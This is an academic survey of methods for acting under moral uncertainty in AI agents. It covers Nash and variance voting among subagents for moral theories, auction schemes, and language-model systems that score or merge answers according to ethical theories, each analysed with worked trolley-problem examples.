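Ecoffet and Lehman also considered picking a theory at random at every step, with a chance equal to its credence. If two theories each give a different action the top score of 100, the agent never takes an action that scores 99 on both. Repeated draws are also dangerous. If a theory with 0.1% credence favours shutting down the internet forever, the agent has a 63% chance of doing so within 1,000 steps. Drawing only once, before deployment, would reduce this risk. But many teams may deploy agents, each with its own draw, and every change of credences would seem to require a new draw.

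### Nash voting

In Nash voting, each subagent casts a vote for or against every available action, and the agent takes the action with the highest credence-weighted total. At each step, the program adds up the sizes of a subagent's votes and subtracts the sum from the subagent's budget for the whole episode. If the sum exceeds the remaining budget, the program shrinks the votes to fit, which leaves the subagent with no budget for later steps.

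Ecoffet and Lehman's conference slides give an example in which an agent can do nothing or pull a switch. A theory with 20% credence votes 1 for doing nothing and −2 for pulling the switch, using 3 units of its voting budget. A theory with 80% credence votes −0.5 and 1, using 1.5 units. Weighted by credence, the votes total −0.2 for doing nothing and 0.4 for pulling the switch, so the agent pulls it, although the first theory used twice as many units.

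Each subagent is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to vote in the way that maximises its own theory's total score, while the other subagent learns to do the same. The aim is a Nash equilibrium, where no subagent could do better by changing only its own votes. This differs from the Nash bargaining solution, which is meant to benefit everyone, because an equilibrium among competitors may leave all of them worse off than they could be.

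In the classic trolley problem, a runaway trolley will hit X people unless the agent reaches a switch in time to divert it towards one bystander. Utilitarianism counts everyone harmed, so it scores switching at −1 and doing nothing at −X. Deontology counts only harm that the agent causes, so it scores switching at −1 and doing nothing at 0. Ecoffet and Lehman varied X from 1 to 10. They argue that utilitarianism should need less credence to win when more people are on the track. Under Nash voting, the theory with more credence won regardless of X. With only one decision to make, neither subagent has a reason to save any of its budget, so both spend all of it.

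They then gave the agent two trolley problems in a row, with a single budget of votes for both, and drew a new X for the second. The first decision became somewhat sensitive to stakes, because a subagent with little at stake in the first problem could save its votes for the second.

The double trolley problem adds a middle option. The agent can push a large man onto the track, divert the trolley towards two people, or do nothing.

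| Theory | Push the man | Switch, harming 2 | Do nothing, harming X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |
| Altered deontology | −1 | −4 | 0 |

When X is large, the switch is nearly as good as pushing for utilitarianism, and for deontology it avoids the worst outcome. Nash voting still almost never chose it. It is easy to see why in a single vote between two theories. Suppose that one has credence $p$ above one half and puts its whole budget $B$ on its favourite action. The other can spend $x$ voting against that action and $B-x$ voting for a rival action. The favourite's lead is then

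$$pB-(1-p)x-(1-p)(B-x)=(2p-1)B,$$

which is positive for every $x$. The majority can always get its first choice, so it has no reason to accept anything less. This is domination by majority in its purest form.

Ecoffet and Lehman included the third row of the table, which is not a serious moral theory, so that a subagent would not know during training which opponent it faced. They randomly assigned each of the two subagents one of the three sets of scores in training, but always tested utilitarianism against deontology. The agent now chose the switch in some cases. Newberry and Ord's delegates likewise compromise because they do not know the true voting rule. However, a subagent that worked out its opponent's identity could go back to voting tactically.

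Deducting the square of each vote from a subagent's voting budget also produced some compromises when the credences were nearly equal. Ecoffet and Lehman attribute these to unstable training, but the squaring itself may also contribute. It makes spreading votes over several actions use less of the budget than putting the same total on one, which helps a minority that votes against the majority's favourite and for another action. In a single vote among three options, the majority needs a credence of at least about 54% to guarantee its first choice, so a majority with barely more than half the credence can't guarantee it.

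These results are qualitative. Ecoffet and Lehman trained each version once, with small networks, and Nash voting often failed to stabilise. For unstable runs, they reported the stage of training they judged most representative of the equilibrium. When they combined the double trolley problem with a budget covering two rounds, Nash voting never stabilised, and they could not tell whether a stable equilibrium existed.

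Budgets also create an incentive that they mention but did not test. A subagent might steer the agent into situations where another subagent has to spend its budget preventing the worst outcomes and has nothing left for later decisions. For example, the utilitarian subagent might vote to walk past a series of people whom the agent could push, if the deontological subagent then had to spend votes to prevent each push. The agent would then seek out moral conflicts that it could have avoided, which is the opposite of compromise.

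### Variance voting

Ecoffet and Lehman's second system takes the tactics away. The program calculates the votes directly from the value functions, and the agent takes the action

$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_a\sum_i p_i\,\frac{Q_i(s,a)-\mu_i(s)}{\sigma_i},$$

where $\mu_i(s)$ is the average of theory $i$'s values over the available actions. To find $\sigma_i$, the program takes the variance of those values in each state, averages it over the states the agent visits, and takes the square root. This is variance normalisation extended to a series of decisions.

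Ecoffet and Lehman derive the formula from Nash voting by requiring subagents to vote honestly. An honest vote is the theory's values shifted and rescaled, $(Q_i-\beta_i)/\alpha_i$, and each subagent chooses only the shift $\beta_i$ and the scale $\alpha_i$. The shift is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect the result. If votes use up the budget in proportion to their squares, the shift that uses the least budget is the average, $\mu_i(s)$. The subagent then makes its votes as large as its budget allows. If the sequence of states is fixed, which is a strong assumption, this gives a scale of exactly $\sigma_i$. Dividing by $\sigma_i$ therefore gives every theory the same budget of squared votes to cover all its decisions.

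Rescaling a theory's scores has no effect on the vote. Ecoffet and Lehman confirmed this in the classic trolley problem by multiplying deontology's scores by ten. Under MEC, the same change raises the credence that utilitarianism needs at X = 10 from 10% to 53%.

Variance voting was sensitive to stakes in the experiments even with one decision per episode. This has to come from averaging over states, because the majority always wins when a single choice between two options is normalised on its own. As a simplified example, suppose that each episode contains just the choice between switching and doing nothing, with X drawn evenly from 1 to 10. Then $\sigma$ is about 2.6 for utilitarianism and 0.5 for deontology. The agent switches at X = 10 if utilitarianism has more than 37% credence, but at X = 2 only if utilitarianism has more than 84%.

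The thresholds depend on which situations the agent expects to face. If X ranged from 1 to 100, utilitarianism would need 86% credence to win at X = 10, because ten people would be a small stake relative to the rest of that range. A theory also gains influence when its concerns arise rarely. Suppose one theory has the same amount at stake in every decision, and another has something at stake in only one decision out of N. The second theory wins those decisions if its credence times √N exceeds the first theory's credence. At 10% credence, this requires N to be above 81, and at 1%, above 9,801. A theory with low credence can thus win the decisions where it has the most at stake, as it might through vote trading, but it can't win every decision.

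In the double trolley problem, variance voting chose the switch whenever the two credences were fairly close, and the range of credences for which it did so widened as X grew. The following calculation uses X = 10 and treats the choice as the only state, so $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of each theory's three scores, which is 4.03 for utilitarianism and 1.70 for deontology.

| Option | Utilitarian vote | Deontological vote | Total at 50/50 | Total at 90% utilitarianism | Total at 90% deontology |
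|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 0.83 | −1.37 | −0.27 | **0.61** | −1.15 |
| Switch | 0.58 | 0.39 | **0.49** | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Nothing | −1.41 | 0.98 | −0.21 | −1.17 | **0.74** |

The switch wins when credence in utilitarianism is between 23% and 88%, including when the two theories have equal credence. When either theory has 90% credence, the option it ranks highest wins.

This seems a good result, but the case is easy. On a scale from each theory's worst option to its best, the switch scores 0.89 for utilitarianism and 0.75 for deontology, well above the straight line between the two extremes. Plain MEC on the raw scores would also choose it for utilitarian credences between 11% and 75%. Delegates who expected a proportional lottery would agree on it for credences between 25% and 89%, almost the same range as under variance voting. The experiment therefore shows that variance voting can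 choose a middle option, but it can't show whether the method bargains or averages. Testing Option C at credences of 70% and 30% would have distinguished bargaining from averaging.

### Learning from the action actually taken

Q-learning, a common learning method, estimates the value of an action by assuming that the best possible action will follow. This assumption is false for a subagent that shares control, because another theory may win the next vote. Researchers call the resulting error the illusion of control.

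Ecoffet and Lehman demonstrated this problem in a version where a guard protects the large man. The agent has to lie to the guard before it can push the man, and lying without pushing is pointless under both theories. To illustrate the problem with made-up scores, suppose ten people are on the track, deontology scores the lie at −0.5 and pushing at −4, and the weights are fixed at 20% for utilitarianism and 80% for deontology.

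After the lie, pushing has a weighted score of 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × (−4) = −3.4, and not pushing has 0.2 × (−10) = −2, so the agent doesn't push. But under Q-learning, the utilitarian subagent values the lie at −1, as if the agent will push next, and the deontological subagent values it at −0.5, as if nobody will push. The weighted value of lying is then −0.6, compared with −2 for not lying, so the agent lies, doesn't push, and ten people are hit anyway.

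The remedy is for each subagent to update its estimate towards

$$CW_i(s,a,s')+\gamma_i\,Q_i(s',a'),$$

where $a'$ is the action the agent actually takes in the next state $s'$. This method has the name Sarsa, and Ecoffet and Lehman call their version Variance-SARSA. In the example, the utilitarian subagent learns that the lie leads to −10 like everything else, the weighted value of lying drops to −2.4, and the agent leaves the guard alone. In the experiment, Q-learning often led the agent to lie and then not push. Variance-SARSA and Nash voting did so only rarely, through imperfect training.

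### An option that nobody wants

Variance voting is vulnerable to options that no theory would choose. Ecoffet and Lehman added such an option to the classic trolley problem, a button that harms a very large number of people.

| Theory | Switch, harming 1 | Do nothing, harming X | Doomsday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −X | −300 |
| Deontology | −1 | 0 | −10 |

Both theories rank the button last, and the agent never pressed it. But adding the button made the agent do nothing in many cases where it would otherwise have pulled the switch.

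Take X = 10 and treat the choice as a single state again. Without the button there are two options, so utilitarianism wins with any credence above 50%. With the button, the standard deviations become 138.9 for utilitarianism and 4.5 for deontology. The utilitarian gap of 9 between switching and doing nothing shrinks to 9/138.9 = 0.065, while the deontological gap of 1 becomes 1/4.5 = 0.222. Utilitarianism now needs a credence of

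$$\frac{0.222}{0.222+0.065}\approx 77\%.$$

The utilitarian subagent effectively uses most of its voting budget against doomsday. Ecoffet and Lehman's figures differ from these because they average the variance over states. In the simplified version with X drawn from 1 to 10, the required credence at X = 10 rises from 37% to about 78%. Nash voting was unaffected, since a subagent doesn't have to use votes against an action that no subagent supports.

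Greaves and Cotton-Barratt would leave dominated options out when measuring the spread, which would work here. Ecoffet and Lehman object that the problem would return if a third theory favoured doomsday, however small its credence, because the button would no longer be dominated and would count towards the spread again. A theory with 0.1% credence could then raise the credence utilitarianism needs from 50% to about 77%, even though it would be far from winning a vote. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest measuring the spread only over actions the agent takes, but they did not try this.

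### Back to one weighted reward

Once the spreads $\sigma_i$ stop changing, variance voting turns into something familiar. The average $\mu_i(s)$ is the same for every action and cannot affect which one wins, so the agent takes the action with the highest value of

$$\sum_i w_i\,Q_i(s,a),\qquad w_i=\frac{p_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

Russell and Zimdars (2003) had already studied this kind of agent in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Each subagent has its own reward and reports a value for each action, and a central arbitrator picks the action with the highest sum. The paper showed that the whole agent reaches the best policy for the summed reward if the subagents learn by Sarsa, but behaves worse if each uses Q-learning.

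The reason is that all the subagents estimate the consequences of the same policy, so their expected totals add up, as they do in MEC training. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) uses the same property to break one agent's value into parts that a designer can inspect. Ecoffet and Lehman acknowledge that, once the spreads have settled, variance voting is equivalent to training a single agent with the weighted sum $\sum_i w_i\,CW_i$ as its reward. This is much like normalising rewards separately in language-model training.

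As in MEC training, the equivalence requires every theory to discount the future at the same rate. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives the example of an agent that values both play and work but discounts future play much more steeply than future work. Playing today and working every day after has a total value of 3.20, working every day from today has 3.00, and always playing has 1.00. The agent therefore plays today and plans to work tomorrow. Tomorrow it faces the same choice, so it never works and gets the worst of the three outcomes. No single reward that depends only on the current state and action can represent such a pair of objectives consistently, because the best plan requires the agent to remember that it has already played. Ecoffet and Lehman's framework permits a different discount rate for each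 theory, which would avoid the equivalence but risk this kind of procrastination. All their experiments use undiscounted scores.

With voting, the designer still doesn't have to decide how many units of rule-breaking equal one injury, as she would if she picked the weights by hand. The weights come from the credences, the environment and the policy itself, so retraining adjusts them if someone rescales a theory or moves the agent to a world where that theory's concerns come up more often.

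The weights depend on the policy and the policy depends on the weights, so they may never settle. Ecoffet and Lehman construct an example in which two theories have equal credence and each prefers a different first action by 100 points. Each theory's preferred action leads to a state where that theory has more at stake than the other. Taking that action raises the theory's average variance, to 1,300 against 1,252, which weakens its vote just enough for the other action to win next time, so the agent switches back and forth forever. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest a variant that could learn to take each action half the time, but they did not test it. The variances did settle in their own trolley experiments.

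Keeping a separate value function for each theory also preserves information that a merged reward would lose. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, argue that a single reward allows actions to be good or bad in only one respect, although people usually have several reasons for and against an action. They add that an agent trained on human feedback can offer no real justification for an action except that it maximised its reward. A designer could print a voting agent's votes and see that it pulled the switch because the utilitarian vote was strongly in favour and the deontological vote only mildly against. She would see the considerations on each side, but because the votes are only numbers, she could not tell from them why a theory counts something as harm.

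### Whether the trade-offs are unavoidable

Ecoffet and Lehman don't recommend one system over the other. Nash voting failed on stakes and compromise but ignored irrelevant options, and variance voting did the reverse. They suspect that every method will have some such defect, because of a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow. It concerns three conditions:

- *Non-dictatorship*: the outcome does not simply follow one theory chosen in advance.
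- *Pareto efficiency*: if all the theories prefer one action to another, the agent does not take the other.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: if the agent chooses A over B, adding a further option does not make it choose B.

Arrow showed that no deterministic voting system for three or more options satisfies all three properties. Variance voting satisfies Pareto efficiency, because an action with higher values on every theory also has a higher weighted sum. It must therefore violate independence in some cases. Ecoffet and Lehman speculate that Nash voting satisfies independence but not Pareto efficiency, though they offer no proof.

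Arrow's theorem applies only when the theories' scores are not comparable. Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, make this assumption explicit in a version for agents made of separate modules. One of their conditions is scale invariance, which means that multiplying one module's values by a constant leaves the choice unchanged. A sum with fixed weights satisfies all their other conditions. If the theories do share a unit, the theorem is not an obstacle to MEC. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that researchers might try to find a common scale by asking human experts for scores or for verdicts on difficult cases.

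Arrow's theorem also doesn't explain the particular faults found in the experiments. It doesn't involve stakes or middle options, so it doesn't show why a method that ignores irrelevant options would have to reject every compromise. Nash voting never selects a compromise because its subagents compete for a decision that the majority is sure to win.

The doomsday problem also has a partial remedy. A designer could measure each theory's spread once, over a fixed set of reference situations, and keep the resulting weights. Ichihara and colleagues did something similar when they divided language-model rewards by a spread estimated beforehand. Adding a doomsday button to one room would then change nothing, and neither would rescaling a theory, because its reference spread would change by the same factor. Arrow's theorem still holds, because the choice between switching and doing nothing depends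 on how the theories rate the reference situations. But the designer can inspect and defend that list, which seems better than letting the weights shift with whichever buttons are available. The drawback is that the method loses most of what distinguished it from a weighted average.

Simpkins and Isbell avoid the problem differently, by accepting a dictator. In their test, a simulated rabbit has one module for finding food and one for avoiding a wolf. When they multiplied the wolf module's rewards by ten, an agent that summed the modules' values performed markedly worse. They replaced the sum with an arbitrator that learns which module to follow in each situation. The arbitrator has its own reward, which is 1 for eating, 0.5 for a step without meeting the wolf, and 0 for meeting it. Changing the scale of the wolf module's rewards did not affect the arbitrator's performance. To use this method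 with moral theories, though, somebody would have to write the arbitrator's reward. That would require defining the greater good independently of the theories, and anyone who could do that would hardly need the theories to vote.

### Auctions and other later work

Little published work scales up or revises these two voting systems, even though Ecoffet and Lehman called for trying them in richer environments, for instance by adding the interests of non-player characters to existing video games. Work from 2025 and 2026 on related problems mostly uses other methods. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) plans sequences of actions under several moral theories, but ranks the theories by priority instead of giving them votes. A separate procedure for comparing arguments can settle conflicts between theories of equal rank. Under a strict ranking, the top theory determines the choice whenever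 it favors one action over another, even if it is only slightly more plausible than the next theory.

*Policy Aggregation* (2024) starts from a problem that Ecoffet and Lehman also raise, that doubling one party's rewards can change which policy maximizes the sum. It applies voting rules, such as the Borda count, to whole policies instead of single actions. In a Borda count, each voter gives an option more points the higher she ranks it. Because the parties vote only once, on everything the agent will do, they have no voting budget to exhaust, and the illusion of control does not arise. The parties are people with equal standing, so a designer using the method for moral theories would have to add credences, perhaps by giving a theory several voters.

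The idea closest to Nash voting comes from research on auctions, apparently without any moral purpose. In *Auction-Based Scheduling* (Avni, Mallik and Sadhukhan, 2023), two policies each have a budget and bid at every step for the right to choose the next action. The policies act on finite graphs, and a path through the graph either meets an objective or doesn't, so there are no scales to compare. In some of these settings, suitable bidding policies are guaranteed to exist. *Multi-Player Discrete-Bidding Games; Determinacy, Equilibria, and Complexity* (2026) extends the underlying theory to more than two policies. An obvious way to apply such a scheme to moral theories would be to give each theory a budget proportional to its credence. But if only the highest single bid counts, splitting a theory into two versions would halve the largest bid it could make at any one step, so the outcome would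 again depend on how the designer counts theories.

Shabadi and Mallik (2026), in *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives*, come closest to scaling up the approach. Their subagents bid for control of the next several steps in two Atari games and in a grid where a robot feeds cats. The program subtracts a fraction of each bid from the bidder's reward, either for the winner only or for everyone, so a subagent has a reason to bid high only when it has enough to gain from control. This penalty replaces a fixed budget. Shabadi and Mallik prove that if only the winner is penalized, the cap on bids is high enough, and one subagent has sufficiently more to gain from control than the others, that subagent wins in any pure equilibrium. Their agents scored substantially higher than single policies trained on the combined objectives. New objectives could be added without retraining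 because all the subagents were copies of one network.

This is evidence that competing subagents can learn to share control in environments far more complex than trolley problems, though not that they can share it in proportion to credence, since the system has no credences and its target is the plain sum of the rewards. Deducting bids from reward also lets the subagent with the largest stakes dominate again. Multiplying one subagent's rewards by ten makes control worth ten times as much to it while the deduction for a given bid stays the same, so it can outbid the others until it reaches the cap. And because the winner carries out its own preferred action, an auction over a single choice would never select the switch in the double trolley problem.

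## Language models that score options for ethical theories

Ecoffet and Lehman could write their moral theories as formulas because their trolley worlds contained only a few kinds of harm. Most moral questions are posed in words, and nobody has a formula for how well an answer about assisted suicide fits Kantian ethics. A language model can read such an answer and score it, so several research groups have used language models as delegates and combined their judgements with a formula.

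### Drafting, revising and scoring answers

*Automated Parliaments* (Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler, 2023) proposes a system modelled on Newberry and Ord's parliament. Its three delegates represent deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics, which judges actions by the character they express. Each delegate consists of three AI models. A generator drafts an answer to a moral question, a modifier revises the other delegates' answers, and an evaluator scores answers from 0 to 1 for how well they fit the delegate's theory. The other two delegates revise each draft in turn.

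In their example, twenty people on a desert island have to share a limited amount of food.

| First draft | After one revision | After two revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Deontologist: equal shares, because everyone has an equal right to food | Utilitarian: shares in proportion to the calories people say they need | Virtue ethicist: the same, but people should not lie about their needs |
| Utilitarian: more food for those who can contribute more | Virtue ethicist: as much as each person needs to be productive, but people should give away any extra | Deontologist: the same, with giving as a moral obligation |
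| Virtue ethicist: food for those in need | Deontologist: food for everyone, with priority for those in need | Utilitarian: the same, with the remainder as a reward for productivity |

The evaluators then score the three finished answers, and the system returns the answer $A$ with the highest total

$$S(A)=\sum_j w_j\,s_j(A),$$

where $w_j$ is the credence in theory $j$ and $s_j(A)$ is its evaluator's score. This is MEC with every score confined to the range from 0 to 1. Ouwerx and colleagues list MEC as a rival method and call it difficult to automate, but their own last step carries it out.

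The limited range gives some protection against high-stakes theories dominating the result. A theory with 1% credence can contribute at most 0.01 to the difference between two totals, so Doug's absolutist theory could no longer forbid his life-saving lie. But an evaluator that already gives 1 to an answer that saves ten lives can't give a higher score to one that saves ten million. An evaluator's influence also still depends on how much of the range it uses. The scores that people chose for the paper's 20 test answers have a standard deviation of 0.32 for utilitarianism, 0.20 for deontology and 0.12 for virtue ethics. These figures are only a rough guide because the answers respond to different questions. But if evaluators learned to spread their scores in the same way, virtue ethics would have much less influence than utilitarianism at equal credence.

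The last step is a weighted average, so any compromise has to come from the revisions. With credences of 70% and 30%, A still has a higher average than C, but the modifiers can write new options. The evaluators score only the finished answers, so an extreme first draft can win only if the modifiers leave it unchanged or restore it.

Ouwerx and colleagues worry that modifiers with full editing rights would delete what they receive and start again. They consider allowing only additions, but no addition is likely to reconcile a deontologist to an answer that recommends killing one person to save five, so they recommend allowing any change.

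Ouwerx and colleagues would train each modifier by rewarding revisions that score well on its own theory and revisions with a high total score. The modifier with the highest total in a round would also get a bonus, but only if its own evaluator's score is above a threshold, so that it can't earn the bonus with a revision that scores well only on the other theories.

Suppose the first two rewards count equally and the modifiers can write only A, B or C. T1's modifier writes A, which is worth 1 + 0.70 = 1.70 to it, while C is worth 0.75 + 0.645 = 1.395. T2's modifier writes B, which is worth 1.30 to it, while C is worth 1.045. A then wins with a total of 0.70, and it would have beaten C too. If the modifiers can also write an option F that scores 0.8 on both theories, T2's modifier writes F, which is worth 1.60 to it, and F wins with a total of 0.80. The parliament has found a compromise, but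 MEC would also have chosen F if it had been on the list, because F has a higher total than A.

Ouwerx and colleagues describe the delegates as believing that a proportional lottery decides the outcome. This belief gives Newberry and Ord's imaginary delegates a reason to accept C. But the proposed training involves no lottery. A modifier gets its bonus when its answer has the highest total, so training would teach it that the highest total wins.

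### What the evaluator test measured

Ouwerx and colleagues had little time and tested only the evaluators. They showed three chatbots, Claude, Bard and ChatGPT, 40 example answers with human scores for each theory, then asked them to score 20 more. For the baseline, the same chatbots saw no examples and gave each answer one score for all three theories. The error is the sum of squared differences from the human scores across the 20 answers and three theories.

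| | Claude | Bard | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators with examples | 2.98 | 3.39 | 3.78 |
| Baseline, as reported | 4.60 | 12.23 | 10.6 |
| Baseline, recalculated from the appendix | 5.00 | 12.18 | 5.28 |

On the reported figures, the evaluators' errors were 35%, 72% and 64% lower than the baseline's. These results are not evidence about compromise, because no delegate drafted or revised anything and the system never chose between answers.

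It is also weak evidence about the evaluators. Even the best possible single score for each answer would leave an error of 2.77, because one score cannot match three different targets. The baseline also had no examples to learn from, and without them Bard seems to have scored the wrong thing. It gave scores of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3 to the answer that one should not lie on a résumé, as if it were scoring the lie instead of the advice against it. The ten answers that begin with "No" account for about 85% of its error.

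The paper is also inconsistent about the baseline. Its text describes one score per answer, but the appendix lists three different ones. The last row of the table uses the appendix scores, which reduce ChatGPT's improvement from 64% to 28%.

A more demanding baseline would be an evaluator that ignores the question and always returns the average scores from the 40 examples, which are 0.76 for deontology, 0.53 for utilitarianism and 0.80 for virtue ethics. Its error would be 3.86, barely worse than ChatGPT's 3.78, though Claude's is 23% lower. These chatbots are from 2023, and current models would probably do better.

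### A separate model for each theory

Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023), in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, set out to implement MEC and built a working system. They fine-tuned one small language model three times, on the parts of a dataset called ETHICS that deal with utilitarianism, deontology and virtue. The utilitarian model outputs a score directly. The deontological model estimates the probability that an action is permissible for a human being. The virtue model picks the best match for the action from 695 character traits, and the action's score is how positive the word for that trait is. The program then calculates

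$$CW(A)=\sum_i p_i\,\frac{CW_i(A)}{\sigma_i},$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of theory $i$'s scores over the options it is comparing. If a theory only ranks options, an option's score is the number of options below it minus the number above it. The three credences are equal, because a survey of philosophers found roughly equal support for consequentialism (32%), deontology (31%) and virtue ethics (37%).

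Normalising scores across only two options cancels out the sizes of the original scores, so with three equal credences the system takes a majority vote. Bogosian's 2017 proposal, which Takeshita and colleagues follow, would instead have divided the scores by their spread over a representative set of actions. This keeps some sensitivity to stakes, but Takeshita and colleagues found such a set hard to select.

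They tested the system on the part of ETHICS that covers everyday moral judgements, which none of the three models had trained on. The combined system was right in 82.3% of cases, compared with 76.5% for the utilitarian model, 71.5% for the deontological one and 77.1% for the virtue one. They also asked three doctoral students in philosophy to judge its choices between pairs of actions. The students agreed with 14 of 16, compared with 13 of 16 for Delphi, a model trained on about 1.7 million everyday moral judgements.

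The improvement to 82.3% is about what we would expect from pooling. If three models with those accuracies made independent errors, a majority of them would be right 84.5% of the time. Pooling also improves accuracy when a developer combines copies of a reward model that are all trained for the same target. A test of compromise would have needed cases in which the theories conflict, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not try moral dilemmas.

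All three students also thought that neither system would be a useful adviser to an expert in ethics, and two thought that neither would be useful to anyone else, because the systems gave no reasons.

### Merging the answers of moral agents

Dognin, Rios and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual Moral Value Alignment Through Context-Based Aggregation*, combine whole answers instead of scores. Their system covers care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, which come from moral psychology rather than ethical theory. For each value, they trained a classifier on human judgements, then used it as a reward model to train a separate copy of a 12-billion-parameter language model, producing five "moral agents". The probability that an agent's answers conformed to its value rose from 75% to 97% for care and from 74% to 98% for loyalty. The same classifiers supplied the rewards and measured the improvement,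 so some of it may be overoptimisation.

Each user has a moral profile $c$, a list of how strongly she holds each value. The stated aim is to maximise $\sum_i c_i r_i$, where $r_i$ is the reward for value $i$, which is a weighted average with the profile in place of credences. But the component that combines the answers does not train on this sum. It is another language model, which reads the five agents' answers $t_1,\dots,t_5$ and the profile and writes a new answer

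$$Y=\mathcal M(t_1,\dots,t_5,c).$$

In training, the model learns to reproduce the human-written answers in a dataset, so no formula determines how much each value counts. A value with a weight of 0.3 might have no effect on the answer or might control it. To find out, a tester would have to vary the profile while keeping the question fixed, and Dognin and colleagues report no such test. The profiles come from the dataset's annotations, which label the moral values in pairs of questions and answers, so they may poorly reflect what real users believe.

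The scores measure how many words and phrases an answer shares with the human-written one. The full system scored highest, but it was also the only one trained to reproduce the human-written answers. When Dognin and colleagues asked an ordinary Llama model to combine the agents' answers, it scored lowest of all the systems. This suggests that most of the benefit came from training on the dataset.

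Wu, Bouneffouf and Hsu (2026), in *Contextual Value Alignment via Multilayer Combinatorial Fusion*, return to explicit formulas. They also train five moral agents, then use a language model to split the agents' answers into single moral claims and join the claims in pairs. One pair might combine a claim about care with one about fairness, so this step creates new options, as the modifiers do in an Automated Parliament. A classifier scores each pair $d$ on all five values, and the program combines the scores or the rankings. It uses either equal weights or weights based on what Wu and colleagues call diversity strength, $D_j$:

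$$s(d)=\frac{\sum_j D_j\,s_j(d)}{\sum_j D_j}$$

Diversity strength gives a value a large weight if its scores have an unusual distribution, whichever options it favours. It is neither a credence nor a measure of moral disagreement. The program sorts each value's scores from highest to lowest and measures how far the sorted list is from those of the other values. If care scores three options at 1, 0.5 and 0, and authority scores them at 0, 0.5 and 1, the two values rank the options in opposite orders, but their sorted lists are identical, so the diversity between them is zero.

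Combining two or more of the five values in each of four ways gives 104 combinations. The program keeps five of those with the highest diversity strength and repeats the process until they hardly differ. On one question that the paper reports in detail, the best combination scored 0.866 for similarity to the human answer, compared with 0.858 for the best single value in the first round.

Weights that depend on context can also lead an agent to violate the weak Pareto principle, which requires it to prefer an option that every theory prefers. Consequentialist judgements, for example, assume that one can tell how an action will change the world, which is often untrue. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2026) show that an agent that takes such factors into account can violate the principle. They compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses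 in the combined data.

For example, suppose that option X scores 0.9 on consequentialism and 0.5 on deontology, while Y scores 0.8 and 0.4. If the effects of X are hard to predict, the agent might give consequentialism a weight of 20% when assessing X and 80% when assessing Y. X then gets 0.58 and Y gets 0.72, so Y wins even though X scores higher on both theories. Szabo and Modgil blame aggregation methods that ignore context. A designer who wants to keep the Pareto principle can still let the weights depend on the question, as long as they are the same for every answer to it.

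### Judgements as a training reward

All of these systems consult their models whenever a question comes up. In *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025) instead use a language model's moral judgements to help train a reinforcement learning agent. The agent first learns its task in the usual way. It is then trained again with an "ethical layer" that does not depend on the task, in which the language model's feedback replaces human feedback.

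This turns the judgements into a reward, so the designer can choose from the same rules for combining them as with reward models, and the agent can learn to exploit any consistent error in them. If the agent keeps its original task reward, the designer also has to decide how much weight to give the moral reward relative to the task reward, and credences in moral theories do not determine that weight.

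*Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025) describes a way to combine several language models' scores for how acceptable an action is, taking into account an estimate of each model's reliability. This suits models that are meant to estimate the same thing, as does a penalty for disagreement between copies of one reward model. Methods of this kind tend to treat a rater who often disagrees with the others as unreliable, so if each model represented a different ethical theory, a minority theory would lose influence simply for being in the minority.

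Another approach lets the language model choose the rule. *MET* (2026) prompts the model to select criteria for the situation and lists several ways to handle moral uncertainty, including choosing the most probable answer, maximising expected value and maximin. With credences of 70% and 30%, maximising expected value selects A and maximin selects C, so a model that chooses the rule after reading the case can also choose the outcome.

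### Whether a delegate represents its theory

A formula for combining scores is useful only if each delegate's scores are close to what its theory implies. The training data often don't match the theories. Takeshita and colleagues acknowledge that the people who labelled the utilitarian part of ETHICS judged the well-being of the person in each sentence, whereas utilitarianism counts everyone affected. In the examples for Automated Parliaments, the answer that people should help a stranger even at great personal sacrifice scores 0.6 for utilitarianism and 0.8 for deontology, which is surprising because a standard objection to utilitarianism is that it demands too much sacrifice.

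Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar observe in *Beyond Verdicts* that evaluations of moral competence mostly check whether a language model matches human judgements. That is the wrong test for a delegate, because a delegate sometimes has to disagree with most people. For example, a delegate for strict deontology should reject a lie even when nearly everyone would tell it.

In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) tried to train models to reason within one ethical theory. They used 680 scenarios in which human annotators had disagreed about which of two actions was better. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned through each scenario under each theory and chose an action, which An and Du treated as the correct answer for that theory.

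They then used GRPO to train a separate copy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for each theory. Each copy earned 3 points for choosing its theory's action, lost 1 for choosing the other action and lost 3 if its choice was unclear. It could also earn up to 2 points for using words associated with the theory. They tested the copies on 50 scenarios not used in training, with a prompt that mentioned no theory.

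| Theory | Alignment score before training | Best score during training |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.207 | 0.964 |
| Deontology | 0.207 | 0.657 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.586 | 0.586 (no gain) |

The gains of 0.757 for utilitarianism and 0.450 for deontology show that training can move a model towards a chosen theory in new cases. An and Du measure how often the model picks each theory's action, then apply a softmax, which turns the three rates $s_f$ into shares proportional to $e^{s_f/\tau}$. The utilitarian score of 0.964 therefore does not mean that 96% of the choices were utilitarian. A lower temperature $\tau$ exaggerates the differences between the rates more. If $\tau$ were 0.1, a utilitarian rate about 0.4 higher than each of the other two would be enough for that score.

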